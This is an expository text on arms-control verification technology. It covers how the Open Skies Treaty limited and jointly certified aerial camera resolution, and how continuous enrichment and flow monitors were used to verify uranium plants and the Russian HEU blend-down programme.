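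The table is only a rough guide. Its figures date back to the 1950s, and none of its sources specifies which measure of resolution it uses. One of the study's illustrations, a satellite image of a military depot at Tiraspol in Moldova, suggests that analysts can do better than the table implies. The image has a pixel size of 1 metre, or about 2 metres by the traditional measure, which is too coarse even to detect a vehicle according to the table. Dunay and colleagues nevertheless recognise military trucks in it, some towing artillery. The setting helps, because an analyst expects to find trucks in a depot.

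Open Skies crews also usually photographed each point from two positions. Viewing the two photographs together gives an impression of depth and makes objects easier to identify. The resolution limit does not restrict this, so a host that relied on the table alone would have overestimated its protection.

### The minimum height

Article IV limits the resolution a camera achieves at a minimum height above the ground, and the crew may not use the camera below that height. A state could therefore install an excellent lens if its aircraft flew high enough.

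Annex D left the method of calculating this height to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body in which members settle technical questions, and set a deadline of 30 June 1992. The Commission adopted a formula on 29 June. The Dutch treaty gazette prints the full decision in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim* (2002). In the notation that Dunay and colleagues use, the formula is:

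$$H_{\min} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i \left(\frac{L_a}{L_i}\right)\left(\frac{K_a}{K_i}\right)^{m}$$

- $H_{\min}$ is the minimum height above the ground, in metres.
- $n$ is the number of passes over the calibration target, which must be at least five.
- $H_i$ is the aircraft's height when it photographed the target on pass $i$.
- $L_a$ is the agreed resolution of 30 centimetres.
- $L_i$ is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bars that inspectors can separate in the photograph from pass $i$.
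- $K_a$ is the agreed contrast, expressed as a modulation of 0.4.
- $K_i$ is the contrast of the target in the photograph, also expressed as a modulation.
- $m$ is an exponent of 0.45, which comes from laboratory tests of several lenses.

Modulation expresses the contrast between the black and white bars. If the white bars expose the film $C$ times as much as the black bars, the modulation is $(C-1)/(C+1)$. A contrast of 4 to 1 gives 0.6, and the agreed value of 0.4 corresponds to about 2.3 to 1.

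The first fraction in the formula adjusts for height. If a camera flies twice as high, the narrowest bars it can separate are twice as wide. The second fraction adjusts for contrast, because a camera can separate finer bars when the contrast between them is stronger.

Suppose a camera photographs the target from 2,000 metres with a contrast of 4 to 1, and the narrowest bars inspectors can separate are 25 centimetres wide on all five passes. The height adjustment is 30/25, or 1.2. The contrast adjustment is (0.4/0.6) to the power of 0.45, or about 0.83. Multiplying 2,000 metres by both gives a minimum height of about 2,000 metres. If a second camera with a sharper lens separates 12.5-centimetre bars under the same conditions, its height adjustment is 2.4 and its minimum height is about 4,000 metres.

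At their minimum heights, the two cameras record the same detail. The better lens can still be useful because its camera can fly higher and photograph a wider area. According to Spitzer, an American film camera pointing straight down covered a strip about 3 kilometres wide from about 2,000 metres, while a panoramic camera covered 12.5 to 23.2 kilometres from 10,800 metres. Clouds are more likely to block the view from higher up, so states also wanted cameras for low flights. Russia's digital system uses separate groups of lenses for heights of roughly 1,100, 3,400 and 6,600 metres.

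### How contrast and measurement affected the limit

The minimum height depended heavily on the agreed contrast, which Annex D let the Commission set anywhere from 1.6 to 1 up to 4 to 1. For the first camera in the example, the lowest value would have given a minimum height of about 1,560 metres and the highest 2,400 metres. Because an aircraft records more detail when it flies lower, the Commission could have considerably changed what the inspectors saw without altering the 30-centimetre limit.

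By the same calculation, at its minimum height of 2,000 metres the first camera can separate 25-centimetre bars with a contrast of 4 to 1, so 30 centimetres is not an absolute limit on visible detail. Bright markings on a dark surface may show up more clearly than the limit suggests, and a green vehicle on grass less clearly.

Annex D requires a contrast of at least 5 to 1 on the target itself. When testing a camera that points downwards, the aircraft must fly directly over the target and parallel to it. The German target, painted on folding aluminium sheets, has 19 pairs of black bars. The widest bars measure 50 centimetres and the narrowest 6.25, and each pair is about 11 per cent narrower than the one before. Inspectors examine the original film negative through a magnifier and judge which is the narrowest pair whose bars they can tell apart. If two inspectors disagree by one pair, their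 results for the minimum height differ by about 12 per cent.

Weather also matters because haze reduces contrast. Annex D requires clear daytime conditions for the test, and Dunay and colleagues report that American measurements in clear weather fitted the formula. Crews use air pressure to determine their height, which introduces another error. In practice, the parties tolerated resolutions of 25 to 35 centimetres.

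An aircraft's height above the ground also changes with the terrain. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Methodology for Calculating the Minimum Permissible Flight Altitude* (1994) therefore deals separately with altitude, which pilots measure from sea level.

### Digital images

With film, the inspectors examined a physical negative. A digital camera records numbers that software turns into an image, and the software affects which bars an inspector can separate. A lens reduces the contrast between fine bars, but some contrast often remains. Sharpening software can restore some of the lost contrast, although it also amplifies noise. Software can also combine several overlapping images to recover details smaller than one pixel. The same camera at the same height might therefore comply with the limit after simple processing and exceed it after sharpening.

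Dunay and colleagues show this with a video image of the German target taken from 900 metres. After processing, the narrowest pair of bars the camera resolved is clearly recognisable.

The Commission began to address the problem in 1994 by adopting rules for testing video cameras, calibrating the ground equipment that processed their recordings, and formatting the data. In 2006 its working group on sensors began intensive work on digital aerial cameras. After many tests, the Commission allowed them under the existing category of video cameras.

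The later rules control the processing as well as the camera and its height. As Spitzer describes the process, inspectors from the host country check the height on board during the flight. Afterwards, both sides watch as the agreed software turns the raw data into images in an agreed format. They check the copies, erase the raw data and verify the erasure. The state that provides the camera must document the software for all members. Open Skies inspectors supervise the copying, whereas at Votkinsk the Soviet side had to trust that no second copy of an erased X-ray picture existed.

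These steps do not cover what analysts do with their copies later. An analyst can still sharpen the finished image, but only using the information left after the agreed processing. Erasing the raw data also prevents anyone from reprocessing it years later with better software.

At the treaty's 30-centimetre resolution limit, digital cameras could record more information than the original film cameras. The film was black and white, while the digital cameras could record colour and near-infrared light. Near-infrared images can reveal camouflage made from cut branches, because dying leaves reflect less of this light than living ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), some critics of a Russian request in 2016 argued that digital sensors would give Russia an intelligence advantage.

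### Competition from satellites

In 2004, the best commercial satellites had a pixel size of 60 centimetres, so Open Skies photographs were clearly sharper. By 2019, Spitzer considered the treaty's 30-centimetre images comparable, but not superior, to commercial images from the WorldView-3 and WorldView-4 satellites. Anyone who could pay for satellite images could then see roughly as much detail as the treaty allowed, so the limit did less to protect a host's secrets.

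The treaty's 3-metre limit on radar resolution became outdated faster. Dunay and colleagues expected a German commercial satellite with 1-metre resolution to surpass it within a few years. Participants in the trial flights of the 1990s had already found that radar images at 3 metres might contain too little information to justify their cost.

The 50-centimetre infrared limit held up much better against satellites. Heat radiation has a wavelength roughly 20 times that of visible light, so a satellite needs a much larger mirror to produce an equally sharp image. Dunay and colleagues estimated that matching the limit from orbit would require a mirror at least 5 metres across. In 2019 the American Landsat satellites offered a thermal infrared resolution of 60 metres. But members were slow to use this advantage. Spitzer describes Germany as the first to operate a thermal infrared camera system,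 and he expected its resolution to be only 90 to 130 centimetres.

The members could have changed the limits without a new round of ratification, because Article IV lets the Commission approve better sensors if every member agrees. By 2019 they had used this provision to admit digital cameras, but they kept the 30-centimetre limit.

The flights still had advantages over satellites. An aircraft could fly below some clouds, and the inspectors could choose a route over the sites that concerned them. Spitzer, who co-wrote the 2004 study and favours the treaty, estimates that one flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites for less than the price of the same number of satellite images. Germany paid about €50,000 per flight to rent a Swedish aircraft, excluding the German team's salaries, and spent about €120 million on an aircraft of its own.

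The flights also produced images that were harder to dispute than commercial satellite images. A satellite company usually processes its images alone, using secret methods. Under Open Skies, the host and the inspectors processed the images together and each received a copy, so the host could not easily dismiss a picture as a forgery when its own copy showed the same thing.

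## How states certified Open Skies sensors together

A minimum height protects a host only if the host trusts the measurements behind it. The members of the Open Skies Treaty therefore made these measurements jointly, in a procedure called certification. Before an aircraft could fly over any member's territory, the states it might photograph could send experts to examine it and watch its sensors operate. The aircraft was ready for use when every participating state had agreed on a written report, whereas at Votkinsk the two governments had quarrelled over whether the scanner was ready.

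### From technical data to a signed report

The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* reproduces the treaty annexes that govern the procedure. A state that wanted to use an aircraft first sent all other members technical data on each sensor, including the field of view, focal length and sharpness of each lens. It then gave at least 60 days' notice of a seven-day certification event. Unless the members agreed otherwise, no more than 40 experts could attend, with at most four from any one state.

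At least 14 days before the certification event, the state that owned the aircraft sent the participants photographs of each sensor, a description of its parts and operating instructions. Before the examination began, it also gave them its own test results, which showed how resolution changed with height for each type of film. The experts could then compare the owner's predictions with what they saw.

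The ground examination lasted up to three eight-hour periods. The owner had to give access to the whole aircraft, supply power to run the sensors, and remove panels that blocked the view of a sensor. The experts could take measurements and make recordings, which they kept without the owner's review. For the owner's security, both sides listed every item the experts brought, and the owner checked afterwards that none had been left on board.

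The aircraft then flew over the calibration targets. The experts could inspect the targets beforehand, watch the crew operate the sensors and follow the film from the opening of the cassette through development. According to Dunay and colleagues, the aircraft made a separate set of passes for each combination of camera, lens, film and filter.

Ten analysts from different countries each estimated the resolution from the negatives. The organisers discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the other eight, which reduced the influence of any one analyst or government. If one of the eight analysts chose the next pair of bars on the German target, the average changed by only about 1.5 per cent. The participants entered the result into the treaty's formula to get the minimum height.

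The final report recorded the minimum heights and confirmed that the sensors and their covers met the treaty's requirements. States that did not attend could not reject its conclusions, and if no other state came, the owner tested the aircraft alone. But the aircraft could not make observation flights until the participants agreed on the report. Annex D set no deadline for agreement and did not require an objecting state to give reasons.

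### Checks on every mission

When several aircraft of the same type and model had identical sensors, the *Treaty on Open Skies* required a state to submit only one of them for certification. Certification therefore could not show that a second aircraft carried the same lenses, or that the first still had them a year later, so the host checked the aircraft that arrived.

The crew could remove the sensor covers only from outside the aircraft. The host country inspected the covers when the aircraft landed and again before it left. The Russian foreign ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies: Questions and Answers* (2020) adds that some covers carried external seals and that officials also checked them at airfields along the way.

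Up to ten of the host's experts then had eight hours to confirm that the aircraft, sensors, lenses and film matched the certified ones and that the aircraft carried no forbidden equipment. They could use X-ray and ultrasonic imaging, a video probe to look into cavities, and an analyser for electronic signals. Alexandra Bell and Anthony Wier, who defend the treaty in *Open Skies Treaty: A Quiet Legacy Under Threat* (2019), describe the aircraft as "all but taken apart".

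If the host still had doubts, it could ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target that it provided near the airfield. The host processed the results while the inspectors watched. If a camera performed too well, the host could propose a greater minimum height or a different set of sensors, or it could prohibit the flight. It could also ban only the radar, because flying higher would not change its resolution.

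The rules made it harder to use these rights to delay flights. The inspectors normally had 96 hours from arrival to complete their flight, and they could add up to 24 hours if the host requested a demonstration. If the host prohibited a flight after a demonstration, that flight did not count against either side's quota, and the host had to take the matter to the Open Skies Consultative Commission.

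The host also put its own people on the inspectors' aircraft. It could usually send two flight monitors, an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor control station. They could move around the aircraft, watch the sensors in use and record how the crew operated them.

After the flight, the inspectors could develop the film in the host country or take it home. The State Department's *Open Skies Treaty, Typical Observation Mission* (2001) explains that if they took it home, two representatives of the host travelled with it and the inspectors had ten days to process it. They kept the original negative, and the host received a second negative or a direct copy. All other members could buy copies, and within seven days of the inspectors' departure they received a mission report stating when and where each sensor had operated.

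A host that distrusted foreign aircraft could supply its own. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* traces this right to November 1991, when the Soviet Union agreed to open its whole territory if the flights used Soviet aircraft and sensors. When a host did so, the inspectors had to guard against a camera that was too weak. They could examine the host's sensors before the flight and request a demonstration.

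If a state that had used an aircraft believed a sensor no longer matched the certified one, it could notify all the other members. The aircraft's owner then had to repair, adjust or replace the sensor if necessary and, on request, prove its performance in a demonstration flight the next time the aircraft flew a mission. Other states with the same concern could send observers. If doubts remained, any of them could refer the case to the Commission. The treaty did not automatically ground the aircraft in the meantime, but the next host could stop it at the pre-flight inspection.

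### Trials and the first round of certification

Members practised these procedures for years while they waited for Russia and Belarus to ratify the treaty. At Köln-Wahn in Germany in June 1997, 40 observers from 20 countries watched a trial certification of 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and height. Some of the filters deliberately blurred the picture so that the aircraft could fly lower, beneath clouds. With such a filter, a panoramic camera that ten states later shared could be used from as low as 786 metres.

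The largest trial certification took place at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, from 30 July to 13 August 2001. Canada, Hungary, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought aircraft, which flew over two calibration targets, one German and one French. All the tested combinations performed as expected, but Dunay and colleagues report that the two targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent because their bars had different spacing.

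If one target gave a minimum height of 2,000 metres and the other gave 2,400, an aircraft flying at 2,000 metres would achieve a resolution of 25 centimetres as measured by the second target. That was the finest resolution that members tolerated in practice. Dunay and colleagues recommended a single type of target, but the arrangements for 2002 let states identify the target they would use.

When the treaty came into force, the Commission set aside the first seven months of 2002 for certification. It scheduled four events:

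| Dates in 2002 | Place | Aircraft or sensors from |
|---|---|---|
| 15–29 April | Nordholz, Germany | Hungary, Ukraine, Russia with Belarus |
| 8–15 May | Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, United States | United States |
| 19–26 June | Orléans, France | Ten states sharing one sensor pod |
| 8–16 July | Brize Norton, United Kingdom | United Kingdom, Bulgaria |

All four succeeded, and regular observation flights began on 1 August. The third group was Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Canada, France, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal and Spain. These ten states mounted the same camera pod under their own C-130H transport aircraft, and the Commission accepted the result from one aircraft for all ten. In return, the group had to do extra testing and supply information on its other aircraft. Dunay and colleagues count 16 states whose aircraft and sensors passed in this first round.

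### Russia's digital cameras

The move from film to digital cameras put much more strain on the procedure. The Commission's rules for digital cameras date from May 2010 (Spitzer, 2018, *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*). They allowed up to five channels: red, green, blue, near-infrared and panchromatic, which records a single black-and-white image. Russia presented the first such camera, on an An-30B aircraft.

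According to the Russian foreign ministry, only the American experts refused to approve the An-30B in September 2013, and they gave no explanation. The United States consented eight months later, and Russia began digital flights in July 2014.

In June 2015, Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, thanked delegations for agreeing on better technical decisions for certifying digital sensors. She also credited Russia with starting the transition to these sensors.

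In February 2016, Russia asked to put digital cameras on a second type of aircraft, the Tu-154. According to a Brookings commentary that March, Admiral Cecil Haney, who led US Strategic Command, told Congress he was concerned about flights that helped another nation learn about critical infrastructure. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that digital techniques gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports, and with it a significant advantage.

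Officials from the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They thought the sensors were within the scope of the treaty and that the only change was the replacement of film. The Russian foreign ministry later argued similarly that the 30-centimetre limit applied equally to film and digital cameras, so the new camera could not record more detailed images.

The Russian argument answers the claim that the camera was too sharp, but it doesn't fully answer Stewart's objection. The limit caps the detail in each picture, but not the number of useful pictures, the colours they record or how quickly analysts can process them. A digital camera could therefore comply with the limit and still make a flight more valuable to the state that conducted it.

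Bell and Wier reply that Russia could apply the same processing to commercial satellite images. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out in 2017 that some satellites already offered a resolution of 25 centimetres, which weakens the objection considerably. The objection still partly stands, because aircraft can fly below clouds. The United States nevertheless approved the camera on the Tu-154 in 2016.

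### The refusal of September 2018

Russia next presented the Tu-214ON, a newer aircraft carrying a digital camera that members had already approved on its An-30B and Tu-154. More than 70 experts from 23 states examined it at Kubinka, near Moscow, from 2 to 11 September 2018. Spitzer records that the event covered both Tu-214ONs that Russia had built.

On the last day, the head of the American delegation declined to sign the report, though the other 22 delegations signed it. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) quotes Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian official responsible for the treaty, as saying that the American had cited direct instructions from Washington and given no reasons. Ryzhkov called the refusal a breach of the treaty. Annex D gives little support to that claim, because it allows participants to disagree and suspends use of the aircraft until they resolve the issue.

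On 18 September, Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor, told the Senate that the government had needed to consult more technical experts, but she did not explain why it had not done so earlier. The United States announced the next day that it would approve the aircraft, and it signed the report in Vienna on 24 September. A State Department official said a review had verified that the aircraft and sensor met all the treaty's requirements. The government never published the reason for the delay.

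Congress may have influenced the decision. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) reported that a defence law signed in August barred spending on certifying the Tu-214ON unless the government met certain conditions. The article predicted that the United States would keep refusing after the new budget year began on 1 October. Spitzer instead reads the main restrictions as covering new American aircraft and cameras, and American votes to admit infrared and radar sensors. The certification was signed a week before the restrictions would have taken effect, so it does not show which reading was correct.

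The camera had passed its technical test, as even the state that objected eventually confirmed. But unanimous approval gives each participating government a veto that it can use for purposes unrelated to the test. This veto is valuable protection for a host that does not trust a device, but it also means that the device's owner may be refused certification despite good measurements.

### Disputes a camera test could not settle

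The main disagreements concerned where aircraft could fly. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The Russian foreign ministry said it set the limit because foreign crews had flown back and forth there for about 1,600 kilometres, disrupting the region's only international airport. The United States considered the limit a violation and estimated that full coverage required about twice the permitted distance (Reif, 2019, *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*).

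The ministry calculated that one flight within the limit could photograph 77 to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad, assuming that the cameras covered the widest possible strip on each side of the aircraft. The edges of such a strip show less detail than the ground directly below, so the two governments may have disagreed partly about what counted as coverage. In February 2020, Russia allowed an American, Lithuanian and Estonian team to fly 505 kilometres over the territory.

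A second dispute concerned Georgia. The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of the border with a state that is not a member. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states and applied this rule along their borders. Georgia and other members regarded both regions as Georgian. In 2012, Georgia declared it would no longer accept flights with Russian participation.

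For 2018, Georgia refused to approve any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over its territory. Because the distribution required consensus, no regular flights took place under the treaty that year. The only observation flight took place on 6 December, when an American aircraft carrying observers from several countries flew over eastern Ukraine at Ukraine's request. Regular flights could resume in 2019 after Russia stopped asking for a flight over Georgia.

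The United States responded to the Russian restrictions by limiting some Russian flights over Hawaii and Alaska. Russia complained about these limits and about the withdrawal of overnight rest stops for its crews. In September 2019, Russian air traffic controllers blocked part of an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise. Russia cited safety and offered new dates, and the United States added the incident to its list of Russian violations.

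Funding was a further problem. The two American observation aircraft dated from the 1960s, and Bell and Wier report that the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia in 2017. Congress nevertheless placed conditions on funds for replacement aircraft and digital cameras. Some members doubted that the flights were worth the cost when American satellites could take sharper pictures.

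None of these disputes was about whether a certified camera exceeded its limit. Bell and Wier write that no member ever tried to use prohibited technology during a flight. They were arguing for the treaty, and their evidence would not reveal a well-hidden device, but the public record contains no proven case that contradicts them. The joint tests appear to have kept the cameras within the agreed limit, but they could not prevent a government from closing its airspace or resolve an intelligence chief's doubts that pictures within the limit were harmless.

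### The withdrawals

On 21 May 2020, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. The statement issued when the withdrawal took effect that November, quoted in Wikipedia's article on the treaty, gave Russian non-compliance as the reason. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had also accused Russia of photographing infrastructure to target it with precision weapons. A stricter resolution limit would have done little about this, because large targets such as ports and power stations are easy to locate in much coarser images.

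After the United States left the treaty, Russia could no longer fly over it, but American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their images to Washington. The Russian foreign ministry had already warned in May 2020 that the United States should not expect to keep access to all the treaty's data. Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

The treaty has no expiry date and still binds its 32 remaining members, but it no longer covers the territory that most of them wanted to observe. With Finland and Sweden now in NATO, 28 of the 32 are in the alliance, whose members had agreed not to fly over one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Unarmed observation aircraft cannot enter the war zones in Ukraine.

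## Enrichment and flow monitors in uranium plants

The monitors that inspectors attach to pipes in uranium plants stay for years, mostly with no inspectors present, whereas an Open Skies aircraft left the host country with its cameras after a few days.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, leaving gas richer in uranium-235 near the axis. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, in which each stage feeds the next. Enriched gas, called product, leaves one end of the cascade, and depleted gas, called tails, leaves the other.

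The same enrichment machines can make reactor fuel or weapon material. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) lists three ways an operator could cheat at a plant that has declared only low-enriched uranium (less than 20 per cent uranium-235): enriching beyond the declared level, diverting some of the declared uranium, or making extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed. The IAEA aims to detect the secret production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month, and of 75 kilograms in low-enriched form within a year.

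Plant operators want to hide how well their centrifuges work, because rival companies and governments trying to build their own would value that information. An inspector in a cascade hall can count the centrifuges and trace the pipes between them. Anyone who also knew the gas flow and enrichment could work out how much separation each machine achieves.

### The Hexapartite settlement

In the 1970s the two sides could not agree on whether inspectors could enter the halls at all. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls inspectors being refused entry to the Dutch plant at Almelo. He adds that inspectors who stayed outside could not give any assurance that the plant was not enriching to higher levels.

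Six governments with centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) opened the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, joined them. Some of the hardest disagreements were among allies. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, uses released government documents to show that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, joint owners of the enrichment company Urenco, struggled to form a common position. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for the Almelo plant on their own.

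In early 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work (the industry's measure of enrichment effort) a year, the negotiators expected 4 to 12 such visits annually, plus 12 to 15 routine visits outside the halls. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, which is based on the project's own text, presents this as the best way to reconcile credible inspection with the protection of sensitive information.

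Two hours was enough time for the operator to prepare for visitors, but presumably not to rebuild a cascade. Inside, the inspectors compared the pipework with reference drawings and photographs. These records stayed at the plant under the inspectors' seal, according to *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994). The inspectors could therefore detect a change in the layout without taking pictures of it out of the plant.

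According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the project also recommended that instruments inside the halls take a "go/no-go" measurement, which would show only whether the product was below 20 per cent uranium-235.

### How a detector outside a pipe measures enrichment

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with an energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, which pass through the wall of a pipe. A detector outside can count them, but the count alone does not give the enrichment. As the U.S. Department of Energy explains, it depends on both the enrichment and the density of the gas, so a pipe with twice as much gas at half the enrichment gives the same reading. Uranium that has settled on the inside of the pipe adds to the count as well. The relation is roughly:

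$$C = k\,E\,\rho + d$$

- $C$ is the number of gamma rays counted per second.
- $E$ is the enrichment of the gas.
- $\rho$ is the density of the gas.
- $k$ is a constant that depends on the pipe and the detector.
- $d$ is the count from uranium deposits on the wall.

Engineers have used two methods to find the density. In the first, a radioactive source sends low-energy X-rays through the pipe, and the gas absorbs some of them. The density is proportional to $\ln(I_0/I)$, where $I_0$ is the intensity that gets through an empty pipe and $I$ is the intensity that gets through the gas. In the second, sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the gas. At the low pressures in these pipes, density is proportional to pressure divided by temperature.

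A short test at Almelo shows why the correction matters. Baker and colleagues put one monitor first on a tails pipe, with gas at about 0.3 per cent enrichment, and then on an identical product pipe, with gas at about 4 per cent. Because the pressure in the tails pipe was about twice as high, the gamma counts from the gas would have differed by a factor of less than 7, although the enrichments differed by a factor of 13.

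Deposits are harder to deal with because they emit the same gamma rays as the gas. One method separates the two signals using the natural rise and fall of pressure in the pipe. Suppose the detector counts 600 gamma rays per second, then 1,000 after the pressure doubles at the same enrichment. The extra 400 must come from the added gas, so the gas gave 400 at first and the deposits gave 200. At the lower pressure, a monitor that did not correct for the deposits would have reported 4 per cent enrichment as 6 per cent.

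Deposits cause the opposite error in the X-ray method. They absorb X-rays, so the pipe seems to hold more gas than it does, and the calculated enrichment is too low. This error is more dangerous because it could make a violation look lawful.

### The yes-or-no monitor at Capenhurst

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) made go/no-go checks around the clock. Britain developed it for the IAEA, with much of the funding from its Department of Trade and Industry. Engineers installed a four-detector prototype on pipes at Urenco's Capenhurst plant in 1989, and a larger model that monitored eight cascades separately in July 1992.

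Each detector head clamped onto a pipe just outside the cascade hall, where inspectors could reach it without an unannounced-access visit. It counted the 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays and used a cadmium-109 source for the X-ray measurement. A cable carried the readings to a cabinet that inspectors could seal, up to 100 metres away. The operator had to supply only electricity.

The monitor calculated the enrichment and added three standard deviations to allow for random error. If that upper figure was too high to confirm low-enriched uranium, the monitor signalled "LEU not confirmed". Urenco was very concerned about false alarms because each would take both sides considerable effort to resolve and cast unwarranted doubt on the plant. Baker and colleagues report that the margin was wide enough to prevent false alarms in normal operation. In their plot of about six months of readings from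 one detector, the upper figure stays below 5 per cent. The monitor also detected each interruption in the gas supply.

The yes-or-no answer did not work as an information barrier like those built around warhead measurements, because the unit in the cabinet displayed and stored the amount of uranium-235, the gas pressure and the enrichment itself. Inspectors could also see when each cascade stopped and for how long, which gave them some indication of how reliable the machines were.

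Inspectors needed some of this detail to keep the monitor accurate. When the operator first let gas into the eighth cascade, deposits built up in the pipe. Measurements during later interruptions, when the gas was gone, showed that the deposits produced more than twice as much signal as the gas. The calibration then had to change, and Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could make such corrections at their next visit because they always had access to the equipment. A sealed device that released only "yes" or "no" would have hidden the problem from the inspectors.

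Employees of Urenco, the host, wrote the entire 1994 account, so it is good evidence of what an operator would accept but not of whether the monitor would catch cheating. They wrote that the company would welcome the monitor at its newest plants.

### What a yes-or-no answer missed

A monitor with a single threshold at 20 per cent enrichment cannot distinguish 4 per cent from 19. The difference matters because most of the work of making weapon material comes early, when the operator has to remove the most uranium-238. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the tails, enriching to 4 per cent takes about three-fifths of the separative work needed to reach 90 per cent, and enriching to 20 per cent takes almost nine-tenths.

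The monitor also could not detect undeclared production. If an operator fed extra uranium through the cascades and enriched it to the usual 4 per cent, the monitor would still correctly show "yes". The Hexapartite settlement had no measure against this either, because the negotiators left out undeclared feed. Germany and Japan had disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards should cover undeclared material at all. Boyer and colleagues counted 17 to 21 inspection trips a year to centrifuge plants in 2006, none of which could detect this kind of cheating.

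They proposed to close the gap with inspections and declarations instead of a better pipe monitor. The operator would use a tamper-resistant computer called a "mailbox" to record, almost in real time, every cylinder it connected to the plant. Inspectors would arrive at random and compare the cylinders with the record. Cameras would catch any attempt to remove a cylinder between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival.

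Boyer and colleagues worked out how many visits this would take at a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. If the operator had understated its capacity by 20 per cent, it would need about 19 days to make 75 kilograms of undeclared uranium-235 in low-enriched form. They assumed the operator would avoid the 14 days of the announced annual inventory, which leaves 351 days for cheating. A visit on a random day would miss the undeclared production with probability 1 − 19/351, or about 95 per cent. Thirteen independent visits would all miss it with a probability of about 49 per cent, so they would just meet the IAEA's goal of an even chance of detection.

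The pipe monitor also could not detect gas that an operator drew off before it reached the detector. Each detector at Capenhurst monitored one cascade, but at Almelo the natural place for a detector was a pipe that combined the output of several cascades. This required fewer detectors but left more places where an operator could draw off gas upstream. Baker and colleagues accepted that inspectors would need seals or cameras at those places.

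*The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring* (2009) argues that any instrument that flags abnormal material should come with a way of containing or tracking it until inspectors arrive. There is little time to respond at a large plant. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculate that an operator who suitably reconfigured one-eighth of a large commercial plant could, under their assumptions, make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-usable uranium a month, each containing the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 specified in the IAEA's detection goal.

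Later arrangements have kept the unannounced visits. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach at the French plant Georges Besse II in which inspectors continuously receive the operator's own data and unannounced access remains a key element.

### Measuring flow at Russian blending plants

The second system had a different purpose. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy reactor fuel that Russia would make by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. According to *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges*, the fuel met about half the needs of American power reactors.

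The two governments called their arrangements "transparency" because they had designed the agreement to avoid the rigid verification of earlier treaties, as *HEU Transparency Program* explains. American monitors at first relied on visual checks and plant paperwork. From August 1996 they had an office in the closed city of Novouralsk, which they staffed almost 80 per cent of the time. At the other Russian sites they were limited to six one-week visits a year.

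Instruments took measurements during some of the time between visits. The Blend Down Monitoring System, developed by Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories, began operating at Novouralsk in early 1999. *Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown*, by Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, describes a T-shaped junction where highly enriched uranium from one pipe mixed with low-enriched blend stock from another, and the diluted product left through a third. The system measured enrichment and uranium-235 flow in all three pipes without cutting into them.

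To measure flow, the system repeatedly opened a shutter to expose the gas to a neutron source beside the pipe. The neutrons split a few uranium-235 nuclei, and the fragments travelled with the gas, giving off gamma rays that a detector picked up further along. The delay between the shutter's opening and the rise in gamma rays gave the speed of the gas, and the strength of the signal gave the amount of uranium-235. Because the fragments carried on through the junction, the monitor could also confirm that uranium from the first pipe had reached the third.

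The three pipes provided a check on one another, because the uranium-235 that leaves a junction must equal the amount that enters:

$$F_P E_P = F_H E_H + F_B E_B$$

Here $F$ is the flow of uranium, $E$ is the enrichment, and $H$, $B$ and $P$ stand for the highly enriched uranium, the blend stock and the product. Mixing 1 kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent with 29 kilograms at 1.5 per cent gives 30 kilograms at about 4.5 per cent. A host that falsified one reading would have to falsify the others to match.

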